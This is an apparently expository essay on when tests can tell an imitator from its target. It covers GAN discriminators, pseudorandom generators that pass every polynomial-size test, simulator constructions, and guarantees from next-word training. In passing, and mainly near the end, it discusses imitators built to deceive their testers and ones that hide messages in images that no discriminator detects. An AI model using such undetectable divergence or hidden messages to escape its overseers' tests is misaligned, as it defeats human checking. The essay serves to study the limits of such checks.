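Very small discriminators can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proves this for single-neuron discriminators, provided that the set of discriminators, F, contains every neuron of a commonly used type. If every such neuron has the same average on both distributions, then so does every weighted sum of them. These sums are wide neural networks, which can approximate any continuous function, so the two distributions must be equal.

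The proof requires the averages to match exactly, and if they are only close, the guarantee becomes very weak in high dimensions. Zhang and colleagues measure the true difference with the bounded Lipschitz distance, which is like the Wasserstein distance but also limits the size of the test's values. They show that if the single-neuron distance is δ, the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most about δ^(2/(d+3)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 97, this is δ^(1/50), so guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires δ = 10^−50. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions. An imitator with a short list can therefore pass single-neuron tests almost perfectly, even though no different distribution can pass them exactly.

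A larger class F gives a stronger guarantee for the same δ, but it makes δ harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues show that the extra error from using m training examples depends on how well functions in F can fit random labels on those examples. When F consists of single neurons, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. But for the bounded Lipschitz distance in d dimensions, their bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+3)), so reducing it to 0.1 when d = 97 would take about 10^100 examples. Training directly on that distance gives a similar rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that stronger discriminators are harder to optimize.

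### Discriminators matched to the generator

Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, showed how to avoid the trade-off for some generators. The discriminators only have to detect imitators that the generator network can produce. Bai and colleagues therefore look for a small class of discriminators that defines a distance close to the Wasserstein distance for every distribution in the generator's class. A small class needs only a moderate number of samples, and for these generators a small measured distance rules out substantial mode collapse.

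Two different Gaussian distributions, for example, always differ along some direction, and a single neuron can measure that difference. If both have the same spread in every direction, the single-neuron distance in d dimensions is at least 1/√d of the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor. In 100 dimensions, it can underestimate the difference by a factor of about ten, which is far better than the guarantee for arbitrary distributions. A Gaussian generator cannot produce a list of stored points, so that counterexample doesn't apply.

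A more general design works for generators that are invertible neural networks, where every output comes from exactly one input. The best discriminator is log(P/Q), where P and Q are the densities of the two distributions. The gap between its averages under P and Q equals the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions, so a small gap guarantees that P and Q are close. A network with one more layer than the generator can calculate the log densities. Bai and colleagues prove that the distance measured by such discriminators is at least about the square of the Wasserstein distance, with factors that grow only polynomially. An invertible generator can produce exponentially many separate clusters of outputs, and a small distance means that it covers most of them.

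These guarantees mostly assume that the real distribution also belongs to the generator's class. Bai and colleagues doubt that this holds for real images when the generators are invertible networks. If it did, successful GAN training would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but other researchers had found that the divergence rises sharply on real data. Bai and colleagues also prove a result for networks whose outputs lie on a thin surface, which may be more realistic for images. To apply the guarantees to a person's behavior, we would need evidence that some known class of generators contains it or comes close. A general-purpose network large enough to store a long list doesn't meet the guarantees' conditions.

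### The best discriminator and the one that training finds

The F-distance uses the best discriminator in the class, while training uses the one that gradient descent finds. The results about what small discriminators miss still apply, because a trained discriminator can't do better than the best one. But a generator that passes the trained discriminator may still fail against another network of the same size.

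Suppose an imitator outputs 200 fair random bits, except that the same three bits always contain an even number of ones. As in the earlier XOR example, a small test can detect this, but only if it uses all three bits. There are about 1.3 million ways to choose three bits out of 200, and a discriminator trained by gradual improvement gets very little information about which choice is right.

Even obvious flaws can survive training. When Arora and Zhang trained a DCGAN on photographs of bedrooms, 43 of 900 generated images contained the same pattern of noise. If real photographs never contain this pattern, a simple test for it has an advantage of nearly 0.05 on a single image.

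Bai and colleagues suspect that imperfect training, more than limited discriminators or too little data, may explain the lack of variety in real GANs. In their experiments on artificial data, the distance measured by a fully trained discriminator closely followed the true difference between the distributions. They also note that a well-trained discriminator can often recognize the outputs of a finished GAN. The face experiments also fit this explanation. For discriminators with a million parameters, the theory guarantees that a list can pass them all only if it has about 10^8 entries or more. DCGAN produced only about 160,000 distinct faces, so a better-trained discriminator might have detected the lack of variety. But larger discriminators did lead to more variety, so their size probably matters too.

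One way to check for differences the discriminator missed is to train a new one after the generator is finished. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes doing this with real images that were not used to train the GAN. The new discriminator trains on half of them and on generated images, and its score on the other half and on newly generated images measures how well it can tell real images from generated ones. The generator has not adapted to this discriminator, so it is a harder test than the discriminator from the end of GAN training. A low score still shows only that the new discriminator learned no large difference in this round of training.

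The gap remains in recent theory. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) separates the errors caused by the generator's capacity, the discriminator's capacity and the limited number of samples, but assumes that training finds the exact minimum on the data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) studies the training process itself. It proposes an explanation for how an existing preference for certain outputs can spread through a generator, but does not explain how mode collapse begins.

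## Is it enough to make the tester much larger than the imitator?

A discriminator with a million parameters can miss an imitator that only repeats a list of 10^8 outputs, and fooling a larger discriminator takes a longer list. One remedy is to make the tester much larger than the imitator. A tester of unlimited size could search through all the imitator's seeds, but a realistic one might be only a hundred or a million times larger than the imitator. Theorists model realistic testers as polynomially larger than the imitator, so if the imitator has size s, the tester may have size s², s^10 or any other fixed power of s.

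### A simple generator that passes every polynomial-size discriminator

Chen and colleagues proved that, if local pseudorandom generators exist, a generator of polynomial size can pass every discriminator of polynomial size and still be far from its target in Wasserstein distance. One might expect otherwise, because a much larger network seems able to detect any flaw in a small generator's output.

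A pseudorandom generator is local if each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, such as five, however long the seed is. In Goldreich's candidate, the designer randomly picks five seed positions for each output bit and then keeps them fixed. The generator computes each output bit by applying the same short rule to the bits in its five positions. The assumption is that some local generator stretches m bits to at least m^c bits, for some c above 1, and passes every polynomial-size test. Chen and colleagues call this a standard assumption in cryptography and support it by citing proofs, published by 2018, that several broad families of attack on Goldreich's candidate fail.

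Under this assumption, they construct a generator network with a fixed number of layers whose output distribution stays at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the target. The discriminators may have any polynomial number of layers and neurons, as long as their values change at most at a polynomial rate. The discriminators' advantage still falls below 1/p(d) for every polynomial p, where d is the number of output dimensions. Another network with a fixed number of layers produces the target distribution exactly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the generator's distance from it.

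The proof has three steps. In the first, the seed and the output are both strings of bits. A small network can compute any rule on five bits, so a network with a fixed number of layers can compute a local generator. By the counting argument, the generator's outputs are a tiny share of all strings. Most strings are also far from every output. With a 50-bit seed and a 200-bit output, at least 99.8% of all strings differ from every generator output in more than 40 bits.

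Suppose a discriminator had a noticeably higher average value on the generator's outputs than on coin tosses. Its value would then exceed some threshold noticeably more often on the generator's outputs. A circuit of polynomial size can run the discriminator and compare its value with that threshold, so it would distinguish the local generator's outputs from coin tosses, which contradicts the assumption.

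The second step turns the output bits into continuous numbers by converting groups of bits to binary fractions, so that 101 becomes 0.625. With n truly random bits per group, the fraction is within 2^(−n) of a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. We assume that some network H produces the target from such numbers, so the new generator passes its fractions through H. If a discriminator could recognize the result, attaching it to H would give a slightly larger network that recognizes the pseudorandom bits.

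The generator still has at most 2^m different outputs, and the theorem requires a target that no set of 2^m points can represent closely. This condition is easy to meet in high dimensions. For example, if the target is the uniform distribution on a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, any distribution on 10^872 points is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 1/2 from it.

The third step makes the seed continuous too, because the generators in GANs usually start from Gaussian random numbers. An extra layer turns every number above a small value ξ into 1 and every number below −ξ into −1, and maps the numbers in between along a steep line from −1 to 1. With 50 numbers and ξ = 0.0001, the chance that any of them falls between −ξ and ξ is at most 0.4%. If none does, the layer outputs exactly the random bits that the rest of the network takes as input.

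Chen and colleagues say they didn't start from an ordinary pseudorandom generator because translating an arbitrary circuit into a network can produce a function whose maximum rate of change grows exponentially with the number of layers. Such a generator would belong to a more powerful class than the discriminators, so its success would be much less surprising than in their theorem, where the generator is the simpler network.

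### The experiment with a 50-bit seed

They also tried to detect Goldreich's generator in practice, with 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. The rule for each output bit, called Tri-Sum-And (TSA), takes five seed bits a, b, c, d and e and computes

a XOR b XOR c XOR (d AND e)

Without the AND, linear algebra would immediately expose the generator. Chen and colleagues describe TSA as the smallest rule for which the construction is believed to be secure. They trained four discriminators, with one, two, three and four 200-neuron hidden layers, to tell the generator's outputs from coin tosses. On new data, all four had a slightly higher loss than answering "50%" every time would give, so none did better than guessing.

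A different test easily detects a generator of this size. Suppose a tester knows which seed bits feed each output and guesses the values of ten seed bits. If an output's AND includes a guessed bit, the AND becomes either 0 or its other bit, and the output becomes a plain XOR of seed bits. For any wiring, some choice of ten seed bits turns at least 73 of the 200 outputs into plain XORs, which gives at least 73 linear equations in the 40 remaining seed bits.

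A string from the generator satisfies all 73 equations for one of the 1,024 possible guesses. A random string does so for a given guess with probability at most 2^−33, and for any of the 1,024 guesses with probability at most 2^−23, or about one in eight million. A computer can solve 1,024 systems of this size in a fraction of a second. Trying every guess therefore gives the tester an advantage of nearly 1, even though training networks of up to 160,000 weights produced no test that worked.

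The theorem still holds because it concerns long seeds. With 10,000 seed bits and the same rate of stretching, a tester using this attack would have to guess more than 100 bits and solve over 2^100 systems. But the experiment is poor evidence that the 50-bit generator is hard to detect. The networks failed because they couldn't represent the right calculation or because training didn't find it, and a larger network trained in the same way might fail too.

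### Proving that a generator passes

The theorem depends on an unproven assumption that would be hard to avoid. Without it, one would have to construct a generator that turns m random numbers into somewhat more than m log m numbers, and prove that modest discriminators, with a fixed number of layers and slightly more neurons than the output has dimensions, can't tell those numbers from uniform ones. In a second theorem, Chen and colleagues show that such a proof would settle questions about circuits that have been open for decades.

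The reason is clearest for a generator that produces bits. Suppose a string is equally likely to come from the generator or from coin tosses, and the problem is to decide whether it is one of the generator's possible outputs. Coin tosses almost never produce one of those outputs, so a network that solved this problem noticeably more than half the time would be a successful discriminator. If no modest discriminator succeeds, no modest network can solve the problem. Yet the problem is in NP, because anyone who has the seed can quickly confirm that a string is an output.

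The proof would therefore identify a specific problem in NP that small networks with few layers can't solve even on average. Complexity theorists have found such results very hard to prove. In a threshold circuit, each gate compares a weighted sum with a threshold, much as a neuron does. Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that the best lower bound for these circuits dated from 1997. Under that bound, a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs slightly more than n wires to decide whether n bits contain an odd number of ones. Even a small improvement of the right kind would prove that the classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Circuits for NC¹ use ordinary logic gates, but their number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length.

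The unconditional results about XORs of seed bits cover only much weaker tests, so a developer who wants a guarantee against all networks of a realistic size must rely on a cryptographic assumption or on the tests that people have tried.

Chen and colleagues built the generator in their first theorem by hand, and they consider it quite unlikely that ordinary GAN training would ever produce one like it. Something in the training process may steer generators away from such solutions. The theorem shows that passing all polynomially larger tests does not guarantee that an imitator is close to its target, but it is not evidence that a particular trained imitator is far from its target. The theorem matters more when someone might build an imitator to deceive its testers.

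### Building an imitator from the tests it fails

A tiny program with access to real randomness can imitate coin tosses perfectly, but a person's decisions may follow rules that take far more computation than the imitator can do. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2008) showed that an imitator can pass bounded tests anyway. For yes-or-no decisions, it only has to be somewhat larger than the tests, however complicated the person's rules are.

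Suppose a clerk approves or rejects expense claims. For a claim x, let g(x) be the probability that she approves it. The simulator, which is the imitator in this theorem, calculates a probability h(x) and approves the claim with that probability. The claims come from some fixed distribution, and a test T receives a claim and the decision. Define

f(x) = T(x, approved) − T(x, rejected)

This is 1, 0 or −1, depending on how the decision affects the test's answer. The test answers 1 more often on the clerk's decisions than on the simulator's by

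E[f(x)(g(x) − h(x))]

The simulator h starts by approving every claim with probability 1/2. As long as some test f of size s has an advantage above ε, the construction replaces h with h + εf, or with h − εf if the difference is negative. It then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and half the claims have receipts. The clerk approves 90% of the claims with receipts and 10% of those without. One test outputs 1 when a claim with a receipt is approved or a claim without one is rejected. It outputs 1 on 90% of the clerk's decisions and 50% of the simulator's. Three corrections raise the simulator's probability of approving a claim to 0.8 if it has a receipt and lower it to 0.2 if it doesn't. The test's advantage is then 0.1, within the limit, and the construction moves on to any other test that still succeeds.

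To see that it must stop, consider the average squared error, E[(g − h)²]. It is at most 1/4 at the start, since h is 1/2 everywhere. After a correction with a test whose advantage is above ε, it is at most

E[(g − h − εf)²] = E[(g − h)²] − 2εE[f(g − h)] + ε²E[f²] < E[(g − h)²] − ε²

Moving values back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to g. Each correction therefore lowers the error by more than ε². Since the error can't fall below 0, there are fewer than 1/(4ε²) corrections. When no corrections are left, the simulator passes every test of size s.

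For ε = 0.1, that is at most 24 corrections. The finished simulator contains the tests that its earlier versions failed and runs each one twice, once for each possible decision. It is therefore less than 50 times as large as one test, not counting the additions. For ε = 0.01, it could be about 5,000 times as large. Neither number depends on how complicated the clerk's rules are.

The simulator may still act very differently from her, just as a program that predicts a probability of 1/2 for everyone can pass every efficient test. If half the hotel bills are forged and no test of size s can distinguish them from real ones, the simulator may approve each bill with probability 1/2. It then approves about half the forgeries, while she recognizes them and approves none.

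The theorem works best for single decisions. For distributions over n-bit strings, Trevisan and colleagues require that no string be more than 2^k times as likely as it would be under coin tosses, and the simulator's size grows with a power of 2^k. If 1,000 characters of text take up 8,000 bits but have only about 1,000 bits of real uncertainty, k is about 7,000, which makes the bound on the simulator's size too large to be useful.

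### Finding the tests

The construction also requires a way to find a test that the simulator fails. In GAN training, the discriminator does this. Hu and colleagues study the general problem, in which a learner sees random examples of an unknown object too large to read in full, such as a person's decisions in every possible situation. The learner uses an "auditor", a program that looks for a successful test. Whenever some test has an advantage of at least ε, the auditor must find one with an advantage of at least γ, which may be smaller than ε. The number of corrections is then on the order of 1/γ² instead of 1/ε². An auditor that finds only tests with an advantage of 0.01, when tests with an advantage of 0.1 exist, could raise the number of corrections from 24 to thousands.

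They also prove that efficient learning is possible only if the class of tests is efficiently learnable. For functions with long outputs, they give a learner only for tests that check whether the input is in a certain set and one particular bit of the output is 1. This class excludes tests that compare several bits of the same output, such as the whole-reply test in the office example.

Hu and colleagues' other negative results show that imitating an unknown object is much harder than imitating a random one. A pseudorandom function has a fixed polynomial running time but passes tests with any polynomial running time, even if the tests choose the inputs. Neither property carries over to an unknown target. For example, suppose that for each possible expense claim, there is a test that submits the claim and answers 1 if it is approved. To pass all these tests, an imitator must be close to the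 clerk on every claim, but no efficient learner can learn her decisions on exponentially many claims. They also conclude that the model's computing power must be comparable to that of its tests or greater.

### Targets that favor the tester

The second conclusion comes from an example that Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, recount from the paper on simulators. If the imitator's size is limited to s', there are roughly 2^(s' log s') circuits it could be. A completely random yes-or-no function would almost always agree with any given one of them in very nearly half of all situations. Exceptions are so rare that, even among this many circuits, almost certainly none would predict the function noticeably better than guessing.

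The argument only needs a function whose values are independent in any set of about s' log s' situations, not a completely random function, which would take too long to compute. Certain hash functions have this property, and a circuit of size about n × s' can compute them, ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If the demonstrator's rule is such a function, a test can compute the rule and output 1 when the decision follows it. This test always outputs 1 on the demonstrator, but only about half the time on any imitator of size s'.

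For this target, a modest size advantage is enough. If describing a situation takes 1,000 bits, a tester about 1,000 times larger than s' exposes every imitator of size s', again ignoring logarithms. So no general theorem can guarantee that an imitator that passes much larger tests exists for every target and every size.

Dwork and Tankala cite a separate result about imitators that use the tests only as ready-made components, as the correction procedure does. Such an imitator must run tests on the order of 1/ε² times to handle every target, so the factor of 1/ε² in its size is unavoidable.

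### Imitators that pass tests larger than themselves

Despite these limits, Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, proved that every target has an imitator that passes tests much larger than itself. For every power k, advantage ε and yes-or-no target, there is a size s and an imitator of size at most s such that no test of size s^k can distinguish it from the target with an advantage above ε. They point out that the result was already implicit in the 2020 work on outcome indistinguishability, where tests could read the imitator's code and so had to be larger than the imitator.

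The proof uses the same corrections as before, but the limit on test size grows with the simulator. If the simulator has size s, the construction looks for a successful test of size up to s^k. Correcting the simulator with that test can make it much larger, and the next test may then be larger still. Each correction lowers the squared error by more than ε², so the process stops after fewer than 1/(4ε²) corrections. At that point, no test of size up to the k-th power of the simulator's size succeeds.

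The lower bounds don't contradict this because they fix the imitator's size first and then choose a target that is slightly too hard for it. In the theorem on supersimulators, the target comes first and the imitator's size depends on it. Suppose computing the clerk's rule for expense claims takes a circuit of 10^12 gates, and no smaller circuit predicts her decisions better than guessing.

| Size of imitator | Best possible imitator | Size of test needed to expose it |
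|---|---|---|
| 10 | Approves half the claims at random | About 10^12 |
| 10^11 | Approves half the claims at random | About 10^12 |
| 10^12 | Applies the clerk's rule | No test succeeds |

An imitator of size 10 passes tests up to about a hundred billion times its size. One of size 10^11 behaves the same way but fails a test only ten times its size. The lower bound describes the middle row, and either of the other rows satisfies the theorem. An imitator can pass much larger tests either by being perfect or by being so crude that nothing the testers could compute would improve on it.

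The theorem gives very little practical assurance, because the size at which it holds may be enormous. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, there can be 24 corrections, and each roughly squares the size of the simulator. Starting from size n, the upper limit is about (2n)^(2^24), an exponent of almost 17 million. A table of the right decision for each of the 2^n possible situations would be smaller than that unless a situation took more than about 500 million bits to describe. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give a limit of n^(10^300). These limits are polynomial in n, as the theorem promises, but they are too large to constrain any system that could exist.

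Weaker requirements give smaller numbers. If the tests are ten times larger than the simulator and ε is 0.25, there are at most three corrections, and each makes the simulator about 21 times as large. So for any starting size, some simulator at most about 9,300 times that size passes tests ten times its own size. But a test with an advantage of 0.25 could correctly identify the source of a single decision 62.5% of the time. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the factor to about 10^32.

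An ε of 0.1 is also too large for most safety purposes, because the imitator could take an action that the person never takes in one situation out of ten. Dwork and Tankala give a second construction in which the error can shrink at any rate we choose as the simulator grows. It produces two simulators that are close to each other on average. The larger simulator passes tests far larger than the smaller simulator with this tiny error, but it is larger than those tests itself. The smaller simulator's error doesn't shrink.

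Finally, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable size exists. A developer can't use it to find that size for a particular person, and checking a candidate would mean searching through all tests of size s^k. Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators mainly in proofs, where existence is enough. In one application, they replace two distributions with stand-ins that bounded tests can't distinguish from the originals. For a suitable limit on test size, the best advantage a bounded test can achieve in telling the two originals apart from k samples is within kε of the total variation distance between k samples of the stand-ins. This lets theorists study bounded tests with the simpler mathematics of unlimited ones.

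### What extra size buys the tester

A test larger than the imitator can contain a copy of it. The test can then calculate the imitator's probability for each claim and check, for example, whether the clerk approves about 70% of the claims to which the imitator gives a 70% chance. Dwork and Tankala point out that an imitator's probabilities must therefore be accurate in this sense if it passes all tests somewhat larger than itself.

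For yes-or-no decisions made with fresh randomness, the value of further size depends on whether a larger imitator would predict the person better. If a test succeeds with an advantage above ε, adding it as a correction gives a better imitator that is larger by about twice the size of the test. The converse also holds. Suppose a larger model h' has a squared error that is lower than the imitator's by Δ. Then the difference h' − h can serve as a test, and

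E[(h' − h)(g − h)] = ½(E[(g − h)²] − E[(g − h')²] + E[(h' − h)²]) ≥ Δ/2

A developer can therefore look for what the imitator misses either by training a larger tester or by training a larger imitator and checking whether its predictions improve. If neither reveals anything, training may still have missed a better model, as in the 50-bit generator example.

This equivalence doesn't cover imitators that use pseudorandom bits. The generator in Chen and colleagues' theorem makes flawed random choices, and a similarly simple generator without the flaw exists. If their assumption holds and seeds are long enough, no polynomial size advantage lets a tester detect the flaw. As with the auditor's pseudorandom selections, such a flaw usually does little harm as long as the seed stays secret and nobody can exploit the limited number of different outputs.

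The forged hotel bills are more worrying, because the clerk follows a rule that the imitator lacks. If recognizing a forgery takes a circuit of 10^12 gates and nothing smaller helps, a developer could increase the size of the tests from a thousand gates to a hundred billion and never detect a difference between the imitator and the clerk. Passing these tests would not mean that the imitator had come any closer to rejecting forgeries. If the hotels later reported which bills were forged, a test of a few lines could expose the imitator by comparing its approvals with their list.

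## Against which tests does training on next-word prediction protect?

The simulator of the expense clerk improves by correcting one failed test at a time, so someone has to find the tests. Developers of language models mostly skip that search. They first train a model to lower its average log loss over a very large body of text, without any discriminator. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A word given a 25% chance adds 1.39, and a word given a 1% chance adds 4.61. This training still protects against some tests, because any test that a model fails can be used to lower its loss.

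### Turning a test into a better model

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, prove this with a simple correction. ("NLP" is natural language processing.) Suppose a test f outputs 1 more often on the model's outputs than on the demonstrator's, with advantage a. The correction multiplies the model's probability q(x) by e^(−a) wherever f(x) is 1, then divides everything by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

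q'(x) = q(x) e^(−a f(x)) / Z

The whole-reply test from the office example has an advantage of 0.6. The correction lowers the imitator's probabilities for "Yes, of course." and "No." from 0.4 to 0.34 each, and raises those for the other two replies from 0.1 to 0.16 each. The average loss on the manager's real replies falls from 2.03 to 1.70.

The loss always falls by at least a²/2, which is 0.18 here. Let E_p and E_q be averages over the demonstrator's and the model's outputs. The fall in loss is the average of log(q'/q) over the demonstrator's outputs, or −a E_p[f] − log Z. Since e^(−r) is at most 1 − r + r²/2 for any r ≥ 0, Z is at most 1 − a E_q[f] + a²/2. And since −log Z is at least 1 − Z, the loss falls by at least

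a(E_q[f] − E_p[f]) − a²/2 = a² − a²/2 = a²/2

As with squared error, a second model with a lower loss provides a test that the first model fails. This test compares the two models' probabilities for an output. If neither model's probability is more than C times the other's, the test's advantage is at least the difference in loss divided by 2 log C. For example, if C is 10 and the losses differ by 0.1, the advantage is at least about 0.02.

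Minimizing the loss protects against a test only if training could have chosen the corrected model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this with a model of people's ages that gives every age from 0 to m the same probability. The oldest person alive was 119, and any smaller m would give that person's age a probability of zero and make the loss infinite. The best choice is therefore m = 119, which gives ages of 100 or more a total probability of about 17%. A test for such ages easily detects the error, but no choice of m can make them less likely without excluding some of them.

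In many language models, the last layer computes a weighted sum of features and converts it to probabilities. If training adjusts only these weights, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight equals the advantage of its feature as a test. At the minimum every slope is zero, so none of these features can distinguish the model's output from the training text. For example, a model that can set only the frequency of each word will match the word frequencies in the training text, but a test of word order will still distinguish its output from that text.

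Nobody can calculate Z for whole documents, because it is a sum over every possible document. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore correct the probabilities of one word at a time, which takes only a sum over the vocabulary. Each of their tests takes the beginning of a real document and one more word, which comes from either the document or the model. Correcting the model with a test whose average advantage is b lowers the loss by at least b²/2 per word. A model that starts by guessing uniformly among 50,000 words has a loss of 10.8 per word, and the loss can't fall below zero. The model can therefore be corrected at most about 2,200 times before no test with an advantage of at least 0.1 is left.

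*Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, the conference version, reports a check of this on a small text GAN that wrote 20-word sequences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Using the GAN's discriminator to correct its generator reduced the loss by at least the predicted amount. The paper concludes that adversarial training is often a roundabout way to minimize log loss on text. It doesn't claim that log loss is always the better choice, and it notes that a lower loss doesn't always mean better-looking samples.

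### From the next word to the next hundred

A test that reads only one new word can't check whether a sentence makes sense. Cao and Vempala's tests read the next k tokens. A test's advantage α is how much more often it outputs 1 on the model's continuation than on the document's own text, averaged over the document's n positions.

Passages that start at neighboring positions overlap, so the correction can't change all of them independently. Cao and Vempala sort the starting positions into k groups. When k is 100, for example, one group contains positions 1, 101, 201 and so on. Passages in the same group don't overlap, and in at least one group the test's average advantage is α or more. The correction multiplies the probability of each passage in that group by e^(−α) if the test outputs 1 on it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

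This lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training text and the model by at least α²n/(4k). The divergence is the model's average log loss per document minus the lowest average that any model could reach. The loss per token therefore falls by at least 1/n of that amount, or α²/(4k).

The corrected model still has to produce one token at a time. To find the probability of the next token, it runs the test on every possible completion of the current passage. A recurrent network needs few extra nodes for this because it can reuse the same nodes for each completion in turn. It keeps one copy of its memory of the text so far and uses a second copy as scratch space. The memory grows by a fixed amount with each correction, so the whole network grows roughly with the square of the number of corrections.

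A developer can rule out such a test by comparing the losses of two models, without searching for the test or carrying out the correction. Suppose the developer trains the best possible model of one size, and then the best possible model of a slightly larger size. If some test within the limits had an advantage above ε against the first model, the corrected model would fit within the larger size, and its loss would be lower than the first model's by more than ε²/(4k) per token. The second model's loss would be at least as low as the corrected model's. So if the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k) per token between the first model and the second, no such test exists and the developer can keep the first model. Otherwise the developer enlarges the model again.

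This procedure must end, because the loss can't fall below zero. A uniform guess among V tokens has a loss of log V, so at most 4k log V/ε² enlargements can each lower the loss by ε²/(4k). If the developer picks the starting size at random from a list of ten times that many sizes, the first comparison is enough with probability at least 90%. For a fixed vocabulary, the final model's size is on the order of (k²/ε⁴)(ℓ + k), where ℓ is the largest test size the guarantee covers. This size doesn't depend on the length of the documents.

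This theorem covers even tests that nobody has thought of. For example, if the training text contains correct calculations and a network of size ℓ can check them, then the model's own calculations of up to k tokens must be correct as often, to within ε, even if the developer doesn't know how the check works.

For ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the threshold is

ε²/(4k) = 0.01/400 = 2.5 × 10^−5 per token

For a model with a loss of 2 per token, this is one part in 80,000. Measuring such a small change takes a lot of text. If the two models' log probabilities for the same token typically differ by 0.1, and the differences are independent, an average over 16 million tokens has a standard error equal to the threshold. Reducing the error to a tenth of the threshold takes 1.6 billion tokens.

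The sizes of the models are a bigger obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and tests of up to a million nodes, the recipe in the proof starts with a model of between 3 × 10^18 and 4 × 10^20 nodes, at least three trillion times as large as any of the tests. The second model is less than 0.0005% larger than the first. A smaller model might also pass all the tests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

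### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the developer finds the lowest loss at each model size. Real training follows the slope of the loss downward from a random starting point and may stop well short of the minimum. If it stops equally short for both models, their losses will barely differ even though a simple test could expose the first model. The theorem also uses the average loss over the whole distribution of training text, while a developer has only a sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how large the sample must be.

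Running time is a more basic problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible passages of 100 tokens, and the corrected model may have to go through all of them to choose one token. The theorem therefore applies only if the developer's search includes models that no computer could run. If the developer searches only among fast models, the corrected model may not be one of them, and the loss can then level off while a small, fast test still succeeds.

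The guarantee also holds only on average over positions in the training text. For ε = 0.1, the model could behave completely differently from the demonstrator at up to one position in ten, and someone who chooses its prompts could use only those cases. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts that never occur in the training text, because they don't enter the average.

A model has low regret if, over many rounds against any opponent, it does almost as well as the best single action would have done in hindsight. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that a developer can give any next-token model low regret by changing its distribution by a negligible amount. When that change is exponentially small, no training procedure can efficiently tell samples from the two distributions apart. An opponent may therefore be able to exploit only one of two models with practically the same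 average log loss.

Most current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. The argument about comparing two sizes would also work for transformers if someone showed that a slightly larger transformer can carry out the correction. Showing this is difficult because a transformer does a limited amount of computation per token and can't try every passage. As of October 2026, no transformer version of the theorem or published rebuttal seems to have appeared.

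Three related papers study prediction error. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) derives bounds for transformers on new text, and *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (2026) considers text in which the next token can depend on the distant past. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) studies how the divergence over a long sequence behaves when no model in the family matches the source. If the divergence were small enough, no test could reliably distinguish the model from the source, but these papers don't show that training a real language model makes it that small.

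Developers also rarely stop after next-word training, and many go on to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers whether or not a person would have written them. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case where the training text mixes short and long worked solutions to the same task, and explains how reinforcement learning then improves on next-word prediction. The resulting model no longer minimizes log loss on the original text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

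### Text that is easy to write but hard to continue

A teacher who sets factoring exercises can pick two primes, such as 83 and 97, multiply them, and write "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97." This stays easy when the primes have hundreds of digits. A program can produce such text the same way, by choosing the primes before writing the sentence.

A next-word model has to write the sentence from left to right. It writes the product before the factors, so it must factor the product. Cao and Vempala prove that if factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, then for long enough numbers the total variation distance between the text of any fast next-word model and the real text is at least 0.99. They show that anyone could use a model that came closer to factor large numbers, by giving it "The prime factors of m are" and reading the answer.

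The test detects this model by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result with the number in the sentence, which is much easier than the task. Once the numbers are long enough, a fast model almost always fails the test, and the teacher never does.

This example shows why the running time in the theorem is so long. A model that can go through every possible completion will find the factors, and Cao and Vempala believe that such a search is unavoidable for some kinds of text. Fast models still have a high loss on the factors. But the early digits of a factor look as unpredictable as a phone number to a developer who watches only the loss, and a slightly larger model won't predict them noticeably better.

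The difficulty comes from the order of the words. If the teacher wrote "83 times 97 is 8051" instead, a model could pick two primes and then multiply them. People often write text in a different order than they worked it out. An author may decide who committed the murder before writing the first clue, and a programmer may write the end of a file before the beginning. Most such cases are far easier than factoring, but a model that works from left to right has to reconstruct a choice the person had already made.

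### Scoring an imitator by the probabilities it assigns

In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor compares adversarial training with scoring by probability, which she calls "retrodiction". The imitator receives a question and gives a probability distribution over answers. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's actual answer. Next-word prediction is one way to do retrodiction.

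Adversarial training makes some failures easy to detect. If people always solve a Sudoku puzzle correctly and the imitator can't, the discriminator can tell the imitator from a person by checking the solution. Whenever an efficient program can imitate the person, the imitator can score well by running it. But the imitator may differ from the person in ways the discriminator can't detect, such as messages hidden in pictures.

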